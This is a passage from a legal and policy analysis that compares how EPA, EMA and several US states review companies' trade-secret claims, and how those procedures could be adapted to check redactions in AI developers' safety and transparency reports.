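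EPA first asks whether the claim would succeed if everything in the substantiation were true. For example, a claim fails if the company details its locks and passwords but never addresses whether a competitor could identify the chemical by analyzing the product, even if no competitor could. EPA judges the substantiation as filed, and the company can add to it only for good cause. The company must show that it could not reasonably have known the facts earlier, that EPA had not asked for them, or that it left them out by honest mistake.

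This test requires no investigation, so it takes the regulator little work, and it gives companies a strong reason to explain their secrecy claims properly at the outset. A state lawyer with no training in AI could apply it to a developer that defended a redaction with a sentence of boilerplate.

If the claim passes, EPA moves on to whether the assertions are actually true. The company gets a chance to send detailed evidence, and EPA accepts nothing that arrives late. If EPA upholds the claim, the petitioner can sue. If EPA rejects it, the company can appeal to the agency's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, and then to a federal district court. The regulations set these time limits:

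| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the claim would succeed if its assertions were true | EPA | 30 days from receiving the petition |
| Send evidence that the assertions are true | Company | 30 days from EPA's notice |
| Appeal to the General Counsel | Company | 30 days from an adverse decision |
| Decide the petition | EPA | Nine months from receiving it |
| Sue in federal district court | Company or petitioner | 30 days from notice of the decision |
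| Wait before releasing the name | EPA | Until the tenth working day after the company receives notice |

EPA can release the name at the end of that last period unless the company has appealed or gone to court in time. Judicial review could add considerably to the nine months. Even nine months is slow for AI. Anthropic, for instance, promises a new Risk Report every three to six months, so it could publish two more reports while a petition against one was still pending.

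The act also has a civil penalty for frivolous trade secret claims. The penalty applies only if a claim both fails and is frivolous, so a company with a weak but arguable claim risks little more than losing it. The penalty would probably deter AI developers even less, since most of their claims would be at least arguable.

States have better access to secrets under this federal law than under their own AI laws. If a governor asks in writing, EPA must give the state the company's substantiation and the withheld chemical name, provided that the state protects them as carefully as EPA does. The governor may then share them only with state employees. The governor or the state's emergency response commission must also identify the chemical's harmful health effects and tell anyone who asks what they are, even though the name stays secret.

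Few companies use the procedure. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), an automated summary of an EPA notice, reports EPA's estimate that the paperwork will affect 55 facilities and take 7,021 hours a year, at a cost of $527,092, or roughly 130 hours and $9,600 per facility. The estimate rose by 4,332 hours because companies submitted more claims for 2023 and 2024. It doesn't cover how many claims fail. A serious justification would probably cost little for a company with revenue above $500 million, though an AI developer defending twenty passages of prose would have more to explain than a manufacturer defending one name.

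A petition-based procedure works only if someone cares enough to file a petition. This may be a smaller problem for AI than for chemicals, since researchers and journalists already read the leading developers' safety documents closely. They would presumably challenge redactions in a famous model's test results, but a dull-looking redaction in the section on internal governance might never attract a petition.

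### Review without a petition

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates the making and importing of chemicals, doesn't leave the review of secrecy claims to the public. Companies must send EPA large amounts of information under the act, which protects "confidential business information", a wider category than trade secrets. Congress rewrote the act's confidentiality provisions, in section 14, in June 2016. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) collected most of the procedural rules in part 703 of the agency's regulations.

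A company must substantiate a secrecy claim when it submits the information. According to CustomsMobile's copy of part 703, only companies whose information EPA collects during an inspection get extra time. They have ten business days, after which an unsupported claim is considered deficient.

Section 14 lists kinds of information that companies can claim as secret without substantiation, including sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, the full composition of mixtures, and specific production volumes. These facts are usually confidential, so checking them would waste time. A state could write a similar list for AI, exempting information such as model weights and customer names, and focus on redactions in the summaries of test results.

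The exemption for a new chemical's identity ends when the company first offers the chemical for sale. Until then, a competitor who learned the name might reach the market first. After that, the case for secrecy is weaker and the public may be exposed to the chemical. A similar change happens when an AI model is released. Before launch, rivals can learn from a test result that a new capability is coming, but that reason for secrecy is mostly gone once the model is available.

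EPA has 90 days to review a claim, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* ("CBI" is confidential business information). It must review every claim to keep a chemical's identity secret after the chemical has gone on sale. It must also review a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need substantiation.

Hattingh left state legislatures to choose between reviewing every redaction and leaving review to the attorney general's discretion. Sampling is a middle option that limits the work but still requires a busy office to review some redactions. It also gives companies a reason to prepare all their claims properly if they can't predict which ones the agency will pick. But sampling works less well with few companies and few documents. A sample of a quarter of the redactions from five developers could easily miss the one that hides a failed test, so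 a state would do better to review all redactions of results and sample the rest.

After EPA denies a secrecy claim, it must usually give 30 days' written notice before disclosing the information, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §2613*, which summarizes and reprints section 14. The notice period is sometimes 15 days, and EPA can act immediately to prevent imminent harm. The company can go to federal court during the notice period to stop the release.

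Even a successful claim usually expires after ten years unless the company makes and substantiates it again, so claims from 2016 began to expire in 2026, as National Law Review's *EPA Intends to Notify Companies Beginning in Spring 2026* (2026) explains. On April 24, 2026, EPA (2026) published its first list of claims due to expire, covering June 22 to July 31, with monthly updates to follow. The law firm Wiley's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* warns companies to request a ten-year extension at least 30 days before a claim expires. If they miss that deadline, EPA may publish the information without further notice.

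Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that companies worry about how EPA will notify them, how they can track old claims, and what happens when the staff who made the claims have left. Some want EPA to group claims by chemical so that they would not have to renew claims for the same secret in multiple filings.

Expiry suits AI well, because knowledge of how to train and test a model goes out of date quickly. But ten years would be far too long, because the AI laws require developers to keep the unredacted text for only five years. By the time a claim expired, there might be nothing left to publish. A yearly interval would be better, since the laws already require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A state could require them to justify each redaction again at that review or restore the passage. To limit the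 burden, it could accept a one-line confirmation where neither the passage nor the reason had changed.

### How often claims fail at EPA

EPA publishes running totals of its decisions under the Toxic Substances Control Act, counting from June 22, 2016. The 2019 figures below come from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The rest come from successive versions of the agency's statistics page.

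| Date of figures | Cases decided | Approved in full | Denied in full | Approved in part | Withdrawn by company (not in cases decided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 572 | 523 (91%) | 15 (3%) | 34 (6%) | 415 |
| January 2021 | 1,581 | 882 (56%) | 602 (38%) | 97 (6%) | 430 |
| October 2024 | 10,229 | 6,333 (62%) | 2,846 (28%) | 1,050 (10%) | 570 |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 6,483 (61%) | 3,042 (28%) | 1,168 (11%) | 573 |

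(The 15 denials in 2019 include ten for which the company's 30-day notice period was still running.)

By April 2025, companies had lost at least part of what they claimed in 39% of the cases EPA had decided, even though they had to justify most of their claims and certify that what they told EPA was true. A legal duty to explain claims therefore does not by itself prevent bad ones, so someone has to read the explanations.

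The rate has varied widely, which is one reason not to treat 39% as the share of secrecy claims that are bogus. EPA approved nearly everything before June 2019, but between then and January 2021 it decided about 1,000 more cases and denied almost six in ten of them outright. In the six months to April 2025, the totals grew by 464 decisions, of which only 150 were full approvals. (These differences are approximate, since EPA says it may correct earlier figures.) The shift in 2019 probably came from a change in the mix of cases or in the agency's approach, rather than from companies suddenly becoming less honest, but it isn't possible to tell which from the totals.

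The table's denials include both claims that EPA rejected on the merits and claims that failed because the company skipped a required procedural step. A company can lose protection for a valid secret in the second way. EPA's downloadable list of decisions gives a short rationale for each one, so a researcher could separate the two groups. AI developers are few and have expensive lawyers, so they would probably lose fewer claims through procedural mistakes.

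Withdrawals have the opposite effect. By June 2019, companies had withdrawn all their claims in 415 cases, against 572 that EPA had decided. Some companies may have expected to lose, while others may have decided that an old claim wasn't worth defending. If every withdrawal counted as a failure, the share of claims that failed at least in part in 2019 would rise from 9% to 47%. The 2025 share would rise only from 39% to 42%, because withdrawals had almost stopped.

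The cases EPA decides are also not a representative sample of all the secrecy claims companies make. EPA reviews every claim to a marketed chemical's identity but only a sample of most other claims, so identity claims make up a larger share of decisions than of filings. The decisions leave out the 4,006 cases in which EPA found all the claims exempt from review, which involve the kinds of information companies can most easily defend. Leaving these cases out would make the failure rate look higher than it is across all claims.

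A single EPA "case" can include many secrecy claims, because it can contain a company's original submission and every later amendment, with several secrets in each. EPA marks a case "approved in part" whether one claim failed or nearly all did. Since August 2021, EPA has counted most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, where it used to count one. The January 2021 figures, from an archived edition of the EPA page, predate this change, so part of the later jump in volume comes from the new counting method.

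Finally, many cases were still open. By April 2025 EPA had received 25,027 cases subject to review, decided 10,693, and found that 6,814 needed no decision, for reasons that included exemption and withdrawal, which left about 7,500 open. EPA's table lists 17,364 as still under review, but that can't be right, because the three categories would then add up to more cases than the agency had received. (The number is close to the 17,507 cases that EPA had finished with, so EPA may have put it on the wrong line.) If the open cases are the harder ones, the final rate could be quite different.

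An AI legislator can probably conclude from these numbers only that a regulator who reads secrecy claims will reject perhaps a tenth to a half of them. There is some reason to expect AI redactions to be rejected more often, because no official currently reads them and developers face no penalty for weak ones. On the other hand, a large developer's redactions appear in a prominent public document, where outsiders notice the gaps, whereas a chemical company can mark a field as secret on a form that few people will see.

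The statistics are more informative about workload. In the six months to April 2025, EPA received 1,948 new cases and finished 1,437. At that pace it would have needed more than two and a half years to clear the cases already waiting, so many of them must have missed the 90-day deadline. EPA also had until February 2024 to finish a separate review of older claims to keep chemicals' names off its public inventory, and it extended that deadline by two years, as the act allows. Problems with its computer systems then delayed the final decisions, and in 2024 EPA sent out decisions for 254 of 520 chemicals.

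A state reviewing AI documents would face far fewer claims. A few large developers, each with one framework and several transparency reports a year, might produce some dozens or hundreds of redactions. The difficulty would be expertise, because a state official might encounter a disputed method for testing AI models for sabotage only once in a career, while EPA reviewers see the same kinds of claim about the same kinds of fact thousands of times.

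### Redaction by redaction in clinical reports

EMA's procedure covers documents more like an AI developer's. A company seeking to sell a new medicine across the European Union sends the agency its clinical trial reports, which can run to thousands of pages of prose, tables and statistical methods. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, EMA publishes these reports after it decides on the medicine, with confidential commercial information removed. The policy defines this as non-public information whose disclosure might undermine the company's legitimate economic interest.

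Before publication, the company sends EMA a version with its proposed redactions marked but still readable, along with a justification table explaining why disclosing each passage would harm the company. EMA considers the entries one by one and tells the company which redactions it accepts and rejects. The company has to explain why the particular information isn't already public and how competitors would use it, not just say that they would find it useful.

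After this exchange the company prepares a final version containing only the accepted redactions, and EMA publishes it. A company that still disagrees can sue the agency in the EU's General Court and ask the court to block publication until it rules. The policy has separate rules for patients' personal data, so a company can't use commercial arguments to redact it or privacy arguments to protect a business secret.

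If an AI developer redacted a whole paragraph about a bioweapons evaluation, a procedure like EMA's would require the developer to split the paragraph into parts. The developer might defend the wording of the test questions in one row of the table, the scoring formula in another, and the model's score in a third. A reviewer could accept the first two and reject the third. The AI laws already permit only redactions that are "necessary", and with a table like this, the developer would have to apply that limit sentence by sentence.

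Separating the grounds would also help when a developer claims both trade secrecy and public safety for the same passage. If each ground had its own column, a reviewer who rejected the trade secret claim could pass the safety claim to someone qualified to judge it.

EMA has leverage over drug companies that no US state has over AI developers. Companies can't sell a new medicine in the EU without authorization, so EMA receives the full reports and can ask questions while the company still needs that authorization. An AI developer needs no such approval from a state. A state that copied the justification table would also have to require developers to file the unredacted document, with a penalty large enough to make them comply.

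The work also takes substantial resources. EMA suspended most publication under the policy in 2018 while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and began a phased restart only in 2023. An agency under pressure is likely to postpone reviewing redactions because few people notice when it stops. A developer's redactions now stand until the state acts, so delay hurts the public. Requiring the state to publish the full document unless it has approved the redactions by a certain date would make delay hurt the developer instead.

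### Adapting the procedures to prose that changes

The four facts in section 322 would work fairly well as questions about an AI document, with some adaptation. One is that the company has told no outsider who was free to pass the information on. A developer could not meet this requirement for a test its employees had presented at a conference, but it could still share a test with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Another is that no other law makes the information public, which would matter if one jurisdiction required more detail than another. Once New York's law had required a developer to publish a method, the developer could hardly defend redacting it in California.

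Competitors can run their own tests on a released model, so a developer would struggle to show that reverse engineering could not reveal roughly how well the model writes malicious code. But developers often test a version without the public version's safeguards. Outsiders can't easily reproduce those results, which show how much depends on the safeguards. A reviewer would therefore need to ask which version the company tested.

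EPA's definition of a trade secret raises a further problem for developers. The regulations rely on the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars. The eCFR reprints its comment on trade secrets in full. Under that older definition, a trade secret is generally something in continuous use in the business, such as a formula or process. Information about a single event, such as the date for bringing out a new model, doesn't count. A testing method that a developer uses on every model would qualify, but the result of one test on one model looks much more like a single event.

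Most states, including California and Illinois, have since adopted statutes that drop the requirement of continuous use. New York has not, and its courts still use the Restatement's definition. Because the amended RAISE Act no longer defines "trade secret", New York's attorney general could argue that the older definition applies and doesn't cover a one-off test result. A developer would answer that the legislature copied California's clause and presumably wanted California's meaning. The state's argument is far from certain to succeed, but the state would lose nothing by making it, and the public wants to see test results most.

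EPA can reuse its earlier rulings because a chemical's name stays the same from year to year. Before reviewing a secrecy claim, EPA checks whether it has already ruled on the same chemical at the same facility. If it rejected the earlier claim and that decision is final, it goes straight to a notice of release, and the company can't argue the claim again.

AI frameworks change often, so a developer that lost a dispute over one version could slightly reword the paragraph and redact it again in the next. A rule against repeated claims would have to apply to the information, however it was worded. If a reviewer decided that the score triggering extra safeguards was not a trade secret, the decision should cover that score wherever the developer later put it. The developer should be able to reopen the question if the facts changed, for example because it adopted a new test that rivals did not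 know about.

When EPA approves a claim to keep a chemical's identity secret, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and publishes this with a generic name and the claim's expiry date. People can then connect documents about the same chemical without knowing what it is. A state could similarly number AI redactions and list them in a public register with the ground for each redaction, the decision on it and the date of its next review. Anyone comparing two editions of a framework could then see whether redaction 14 had been kept, shortened or removed, rather than having to guess whether a black bar in the new edition covers the same sentence as one in the old.

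EMA examines redactions before it publishes anything, so the public never gets a version with unjustified gaps. But an AI transparency report has to come out no later than the model, and developers sometimes release several models in a year. If the state had to approve the redactions first, either the model's release would be delayed or the public would use the model for weeks without a report. Section 322 avoids this by allowing the redacted version to be published immediately and reviewed afterwards. Reviewing after publication seems better for AI, provided that the developer files its full text and substantiation on the day it publishes, so that the reviewer can start at once.

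## Procedures that put the dispute before a court or an attorney general

EPA and EMA employ people to read secrecy claims and decide them. Under some state laws, the agency collects the information, but a court or the attorney general decides whether a company can keep part of it from the public. A state with no AI specialists could adopt a procedure like this fairly easily. The drawback is that a judge mostly hears from whoever chooses to argue the case.

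### Default release

California's *Labor Code section 7873* applies to information that oil refineries give the state's workplace safety division about turnarounds, which are shutdowns for major maintenance. A refinery must hand over the information even if it is a trade secret. It can mark the parts it considers secret without giving reasons, and the division keeps those parts confidential until a member of the public asks for them.

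A request triggers default release, a rule under which the state publishes the information unless the company obtains a court order by a deadline. The division notifies the company by certified mail. From the day it receives the notice, the company has 30 days to sue for a declaration that the information is a trade secret and 120 days to obtain an order prohibiting disclosure. If it misses either deadline, the division must publish the information.

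The division only has to check two dates, so it never has to decide whether the claim is valid. The company has a month to decide whether the secret is worth a lawsuit, so claims it made out of habit or caution will probably lapse.

The 120-day limit puts the risk of a slow court on the company. If the company sues on the thirtieth day, the court has 90 days to act. If the court doesn't act in that time, the information becomes public even though no judge has reviewed the claim. This is harsh on a company with a real secret, so such a company would do well to sue early and ask for a temporary order.

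When the company serves the division with its suit, it must also tell the person who requested the information, and the court must let the requester join the case as a party. Otherwise, the company's only opponent would be an agency that may not care how the case ends. If the requester sues the division first, the company has the same right to join.

The law also provides that the public agency "shall not bear the court costs for any party named in litigation", so neither a company nor a requester that wins can recover those costs from the agency. The provision doesn't mention lawyers' fees, which are usually much larger, so a researcher thinking of intervening could not count on recovering them.

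The legislature decided in advance that some information is not a trade secret. Under section 7873, wages, job classifications and training standards are never trade secrets, and the schedule of a turnaround stops being one when the work is finished. An AI law could similarly say that a test result stops being a trade secret once the model is on sale, which would avoid disputes over its status.

California has at least two other versions of the rule. Section 25512 of its Health and Safety Code, which covers businesses' inventories of hazardous materials, lets a company stop the release just by suing. *Section 57020* (2023) of the same code, which covers information from chemical manufacturers, is much stricter.

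| | Refinery data (7873) | Hazardous materials inventories (25512) | Chemical manufacturers' data (57020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files with its claim | A marking | A written notice | A written notice with supporting documents |
| Deadline to sue | 30 days after receiving notice | 30 days after the agency mails notice | 30 days after the agency mails notice |
| Deadline to obtain an order | 120 days after receiving notice | None | 30 days after suing |

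Under section 25512, a company could sue and then do little to move the case forward, and the information would stay secret in the meantime. Sections 7873 and 57020 only partly prevent this. Section 57020 expressly accepts a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until the case is over. Section 7873 requires "an order" but doesn't specify that it must be final. Once a company has a preliminary order, neither law sets a deadline for the final judgment, and the company has no reason to hurry. A legislature that wanted a decision while people were still using the AI model in question would need to make the preliminary order expire.

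### Waymo's suit to stop a release

An agency can get much the same effect as default release without a special statute by telling the company that it will release a record under the ordinary public records law. The company then sues to stop the release. California lawyers call this suit a "reverse-CPRA" action, after the California Public Records Act.

In early 2021 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. It marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential business information. That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone had asked to see the application.

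The DMV asked Waymo to prepare a redacted copy. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) reports that Waymo wanted to protect passages about its emergency backup system, how its cars navigate certain conditions, and how it assesses and fixes the circumstances that lead to collisions. Government Technology reports that Waymo also wanted to withhold any descriptions of crashes involving its driverless cars. An AI transparency report raises a similar problem, since describing what went wrong in testing can also reveal how the company tests.

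The requester, who was never publicly identified, objected to some of the redactions. Waymo restored some of the passages on January 20, 2022, and left the rest redacted. The DMV then said it would release everything unredacted unless Waymo obtained a court order. Waymo sued the next day. The prospect of release had already led Waymo to restore some passages before any judge was involved, without the DMV having ruled on any of them.

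In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court granted a temporary restraining order on January 31. Two weeks later the DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose a preliminary injunction. Neither the requester nor anyone else appeared, and the court granted the injunction on February 22.

Waymo faced a test that was demanding on paper. A party seeking an injunction has to show everything needed to support it, and the court called a preliminary injunction against a state agency an "extraordinary and drastic remedy". The judge had to weigh how likely Waymo was to win in the end against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

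Waymo filed detailed sworn statements explaining why the redactions were necessary to protect its trade secrets. Nobody contradicted them, so the court called Waymo's chance of winning "very high". California's Evidence Code doesn't protect a trade secret if secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and the court noted that it had no evidence of either. But the requester could hardly have supplied any without seeing the redacted passages, and the DMV, which had them, wasn't arguing for disclosure. The ruling doesn't mention the judge reading the passages.

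Waymo said that disclosure while the case was pending would show competitors how its cars were designed and operated. The court had heard no urgent reason for disclosure, so the balance of harms heavily favored Waymo. *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022), in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, reported that the requester's failure to intervene appeared to be a key factor.

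The ruling didn't settle whether the passages were trade secrets. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022), a law firm's alert, presents the case as a model for companies that have to give secrets to state agencies, but also points out that a court might decide after further proceedings that the information must be disclosed. In the meantime, a requester who wanted to read about crashes in 2022 would still have been unable to do so.

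Waymo's case took 127 days from the DMV's first notice to the injunction, and 32 days from the filing of the suit. Section 7873 would have required Waymo to sue within 30 days of the notice, so the three months it spent negotiating would have cost it the case. Section 57020 would have allowed 30 days from filing to the injunction, and Waymo would have missed that by two days with nobody opposing it. (It would presumably have moved faster if it had faced either deadline.)

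A state could avoid a one-sided hearing over AI redactions by requiring the attorney general to defend the release, or at least to take a position on each passage. The attorney general could also argue that the release is urgent, an argument missing from the DMV's case. For example, if a developer has redacted the results of a cyberattack evaluation, the public has an interest in reading them while the model is in use.

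### Texas sends the claim to its attorney general

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Many states require well operators to list the chemicals on FracFocus, an online registry run by an association, the Ground Water Protection Council. Companies can usually withhold an ingredient's name by claiming it as a trade secret.

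The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Disclosure of Composition of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluids* allows challenges to these claims. The details are in the *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Requirements* of the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas. Only the owner of the land where the well is located, the owner of adjacent land, or a state agency with relevant jurisdiction can bring a challenge. They have two years after the operator files its report on the completed well.

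A landowner fills in a short form with contact details, a statement of ownership and the identity of the well. The form doesn't require any argument about the chemical. Within 10 business days, the commission must refer the challenge to the attorney general's Open Records Division and notify the owner of the secret. The secret's owner sends the withheld information to the attorney general under seal and can submit supporting evidence. Anyone appealing the decision must go to a district court in Travis County within 10 business days.

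Texas leaves the claim to the attorney general's lawyers, who already decide secrecy disputes under the state's public information law, rather than to the oil regulator. The landowner can start the process without a lawyer. The regulator's rule doesn't set its own deadline for the attorney general's decision, which comes under the public information law.

The procedure does less for the public. If the claim fails, the company must disclose the ingredient to the person who challenged it, in the way the attorney general or court directs. The rule doesn't require the company to correct the form on FracFocus. The company can also end the dispute before a decision by voluntarily giving the landowner the information, while still claiming that it is a trade secret. An AI version would have to require publication, because transparency reports are meant for everyone to read.

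States would also need to rethink who can challenge a claim. People living beside a well have an obvious stake in what goes into it, but location doesn't identify who has a stake in an AI model. A state could let only its own agencies bring challenges, or it could let anyone bring them and accept more work. The form used in Texas suggests that filing a challenge, at least, need not take much work.

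### Wyoming's approvals and the 2014 decision

In 2010 Wyoming became the first state to require disclosure of fracking chemicals. Companies reported them to the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, which published the list but could exempt trade secrets. A company asking for an exemption had to justify it in writing, and the commission's supervisor decided whether to grant it.

By 2012, the supervisor had granted 50 of 52 requests, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that was challenging the approvals (Beck 2012). By 2015, the state had granted more than a hundred exemptions (Wyoming Public Media, *Suit Results in Overhaul of Wyoming Fracking Chemical Regs*, 2015).

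The supervisor had relevant expertise, since state law required a petroleum engineer or petroleum geologist for the job. An AI agency with excellent engineers could also end up approving everything if it heard only the developers' side and nobody checked its decisions.

The Powder River Basin Resource Council (a landowners' group) and three other organizations asked for the withheld names. They sent the supervisor a laboratory report on what a competitor would need to know to reverse engineer a product. He still refused, so they sued in March 2012. Halliburton, a major supplier of fracking fluids, joined the case on the commission's side. A district court considered whether the supervisor had acted reasonably and decided that he had.

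In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil and Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the public records law requires a court to decide for itself whether information is a trade secret. The lower court could hear experts and examine the disputed records privately, and the supervisor and Halliburton would bear the burden of proof. One reason the Supreme Court gave for this approach was that the record contained the companies' requests but did not show which facts the supervisor had relied on or why.

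If an agency decides an AI dispute and a developer or researcher then goes to court, a judge who asks only whether the agency was reasonable will usually uphold its decision. A judge who starts afresh gives both sides a fuller hearing, but they may have to pay for the same expert evidence twice, and the agency's technical knowledge counts for less.

The court also chose a narrow definition of a trade secret for public records cases. A trade secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make or process goods. It must also result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to the productive process. The court reasoned that the broader definitions used in lawsuits between competitors are meant to prevent unfair competition, whereas a public records law is meant to let people see information.

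A state could argue that this definition should apply to AI redactions. A method of training a model is plainly part of making it. A test of whether the finished model helps with bioweapons is further from production, and the score on that test is further still. But the Wyoming court chose the narrow definition partly because Wyoming's law separately protects confidential commercial information, and a broad definition of trade secrets would have made that exemption redundant. The AI laws have no such exemption, so a developer could argue that "trade secrets" should keep its ordinary, broader meaning there.

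The justices left open whether the name of a single ingredient could be a trade secret. Halliburton's experts said that competitors could work out a formula from its ingredients even without the quantities, and experts for the landowners' side disagreed. The parties settled in January 2015, so the lower court never had to decide which side was right.

Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure* describes the settlement, which requires companies to give detailed facts showing why each chemical's identity qualifies as a trade secret. They must explain why the information is commercially valuable, how unusual the compound is in the industry, and how disclosing it would let a rival deduce the rest of the formula. The commission had seven days to adopt the new policy. Almost three years of litigation produced little more than a better application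 form, but the completed forms should give the next judge a record to work with.

### How much companies withhold on FracFocus

Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, counted secrecy claims in FracFocus forms from 2014 to 2022. Each form covers one fracking job. They counted entries such as "proprietary" or "trade secret" in the field for a chemical's identifying number. The share of forms with at least one such entry rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, and was about 83% over the whole period.

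Most forms withheld only part of the list. The largest group, 37.6% of forms, hid between 10% and 25% of the entries, and only 0.8% hid more than half. The rates varied a great deal by state:

| State | Forms, 2014–2022 | Forms with at least one withheld ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 63,508 | 86.2% |
| Wyoming | 3,514 | 78.2% |
| Kansas | 451 | 46.6% |
| California | 2,253 | 0.4% |

California's figure is so low because in 2014 the state prohibited companies from withholding chemical identities as proprietary. Only eight of its forms contain such a claim, all for jobs that were offshore or began before the prohibition took effect.

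In Texas and Wyoming, companies kept claiming secrecy for most wells, even though Texas has a right of challenge and Wyoming tightened its review near the start of the period. That gives little support to the hope that companies will stop claiming secrecy once somebody has the right to object. It doesn't prove that either procedure failed, because many of the claims may be valid, and a form with one withheld ingredient counts the same as a form with ten. The state totals also don't separate Wyoming's claims before the settlement from those after it.

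FracFocus tried to reduce withholding by changing its form. Under its "systems approach", a company lists all the ingredients together, separately from the products that contain them, so that a rival can't easily tell which ingredient belongs to which product. FracFocus' *Trade Secrets* page says that this reduces the use of secrecy claims, and at first it seemed to. According to an earlier study that Underhill and colleagues summarize, companies withheld an ingredient in 76% of the new forms, compared with 93% of the standard ones. By the end of 2018, however, the rate was higher for the new forms, at 88% compared with 85%. A less revealing form of disclosure helps only if companies have a reason to use it instead of claiming secrecy, and companies that used the new form could still claim secrecy.

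### Speed, cost and expertise

| | California refinery law | Waymo's suit | Texas | Wyoming after the 2014 decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court | A court | The attorney general, then a court on appeal | The commission, then a court afresh |
| Time | 120 days to obtain an order | 127 days from notice to preliminary injunction | 10 business days to refer the claim | Nearly three years for the lawsuit that changed the rules |
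| Nobody challenges the secrecy | Information stays secret | Information stays secret | Information stays secret, and challenges end after two years | Approved secrets stay secret |
| The company does nothing after a challenge | The state publishes | The agency had said it would publish | The attorney general decides without the company's evidence | The court can order release |

Default release is the fastest of these routes if the company doesn't sue. If it does, the speed depends on the court, and the public may get only a preliminary ruling before the next model comes out. A preliminary ruling is still quicker than the nine months EPA has to decide a petition about a chemical's name.

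This procedure also costs the state little, because the company has to bring the suit. The expense may deter a refinery from suing to protect a maintenance schedule, but a large AI developer can afford to sue over every passage it redacts. The developer might still drop a claim if an executive had to swear that a rival could profit from an embarrassing test result. Waymo, which could also afford lawyers, gave up some of its redactions the day before it sued.

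The Texas procedure shifts more of the work to the state, whose lawyers have to read every challenged claim but get better at it with practice. A judge would have to rely on the parties' experts, which works badly if only the developer brings any. Texas's lawyers know secrecy law, but they too would need technical help to judge whether a competitor could use a particular benchmark score.

All four routes require someone outside the company to object, as EPA's petitions do. An AI law could remove this requirement by starting the developer's deadline for going to court on the day it published the redacted report. The state would publish any passage for which the developer had not obtained a court order. This would produce more lawsuits, including some over passages that nobody wanted to read, so a state might prefer to apply the rule only to test results.

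### Documents the state does not hold

The California and Wyoming laws govern records that the state already has. The refinery division can publish a maintenance schedule because the refinery had to file it, and the requester in Waymo's case could ask the DMV for the application because the DMV had it on file. AI developers keep their unredacted text themselves, so a state would usually have nothing to release if someone requested the missing passages under its public records law.

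The same problem arose with fracking. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013) describes a property owner who asks the FracFocus registry to identify an ingredient that a company withheld. Its organizers refuse, saying public records laws don't apply to them. Unless the company also reported to the state, she can't ask the state for more information or challenge the secrecy claim.

One remedy is to require developers to file the unredacted text with the state. In California, that might allow suits like Waymo's without a new challenge procedure, because a researcher could request the text and the developer would have to go to court to stop its release. But the legislature would have to avoid giving the filings a blanket exemption from the public records law, like the one SB 53 gives reports of safety incidents. Under such an exemption, the state could read the passages, but a request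 for them would fail even if they weren't trade secrets.

Texas reviews trade secret claims without requiring companies to file the information routinely. Its attorney general decides whether the information would be a trade secret "if the information had been provided to the Commission", and the company submits it only when someone challenges the claim. A state could likewise treat an AI developer's unredacted report as if it had been filed. The developer would keep the report until someone challenged a redaction, then send the disputed passage to the attorney general. If the trade secret claim failed, the developer would have to restore the passage on its own website.

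## Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer redacts the test score at which it would add safeguards to a model. The developer says the score is a trade secret, and the state's attorney general challenges that claim. Whoever decides the dispute may find that neither side has offered any evidence, or that the evidence is evenly balanced. Rules on the burden of proof determine who loses in each situation.

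Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a claim. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. Most civil cases use "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard.

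In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which coal miners and dock workers who claimed benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court rejected it because federal administrative law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order.

### Three ways to divide the burdens

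A challenge law could make the state prove that a redaction is unlawful. The attorney general would have to bring evidence that the passage is not a trade secret, or that the developer could have removed less, and the developer could stay silent until then. This is probably already the rule under current AI laws, which don't assign the burden. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 special education case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a statute is silent, the party seeking relief normally bears the burden of persuasion. The Court accepted that there are exceptions, but called decisions that put the whole burden on the other side from the outset "extremely rare". State courts interpret state laws for themselves, but an attorney general should expect them to start from the same rule.

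A legislature could instead require the developer to give a justification backed by facts, and only then require the state to show that the justification was wrong. A developer that offered nothing, or only boilerplate, would lose at once. To test whether a developer had offered enough, the state could use the first question EPA asks about a withheld chemical name, which is whether the claim would succeed if everything in it were true.

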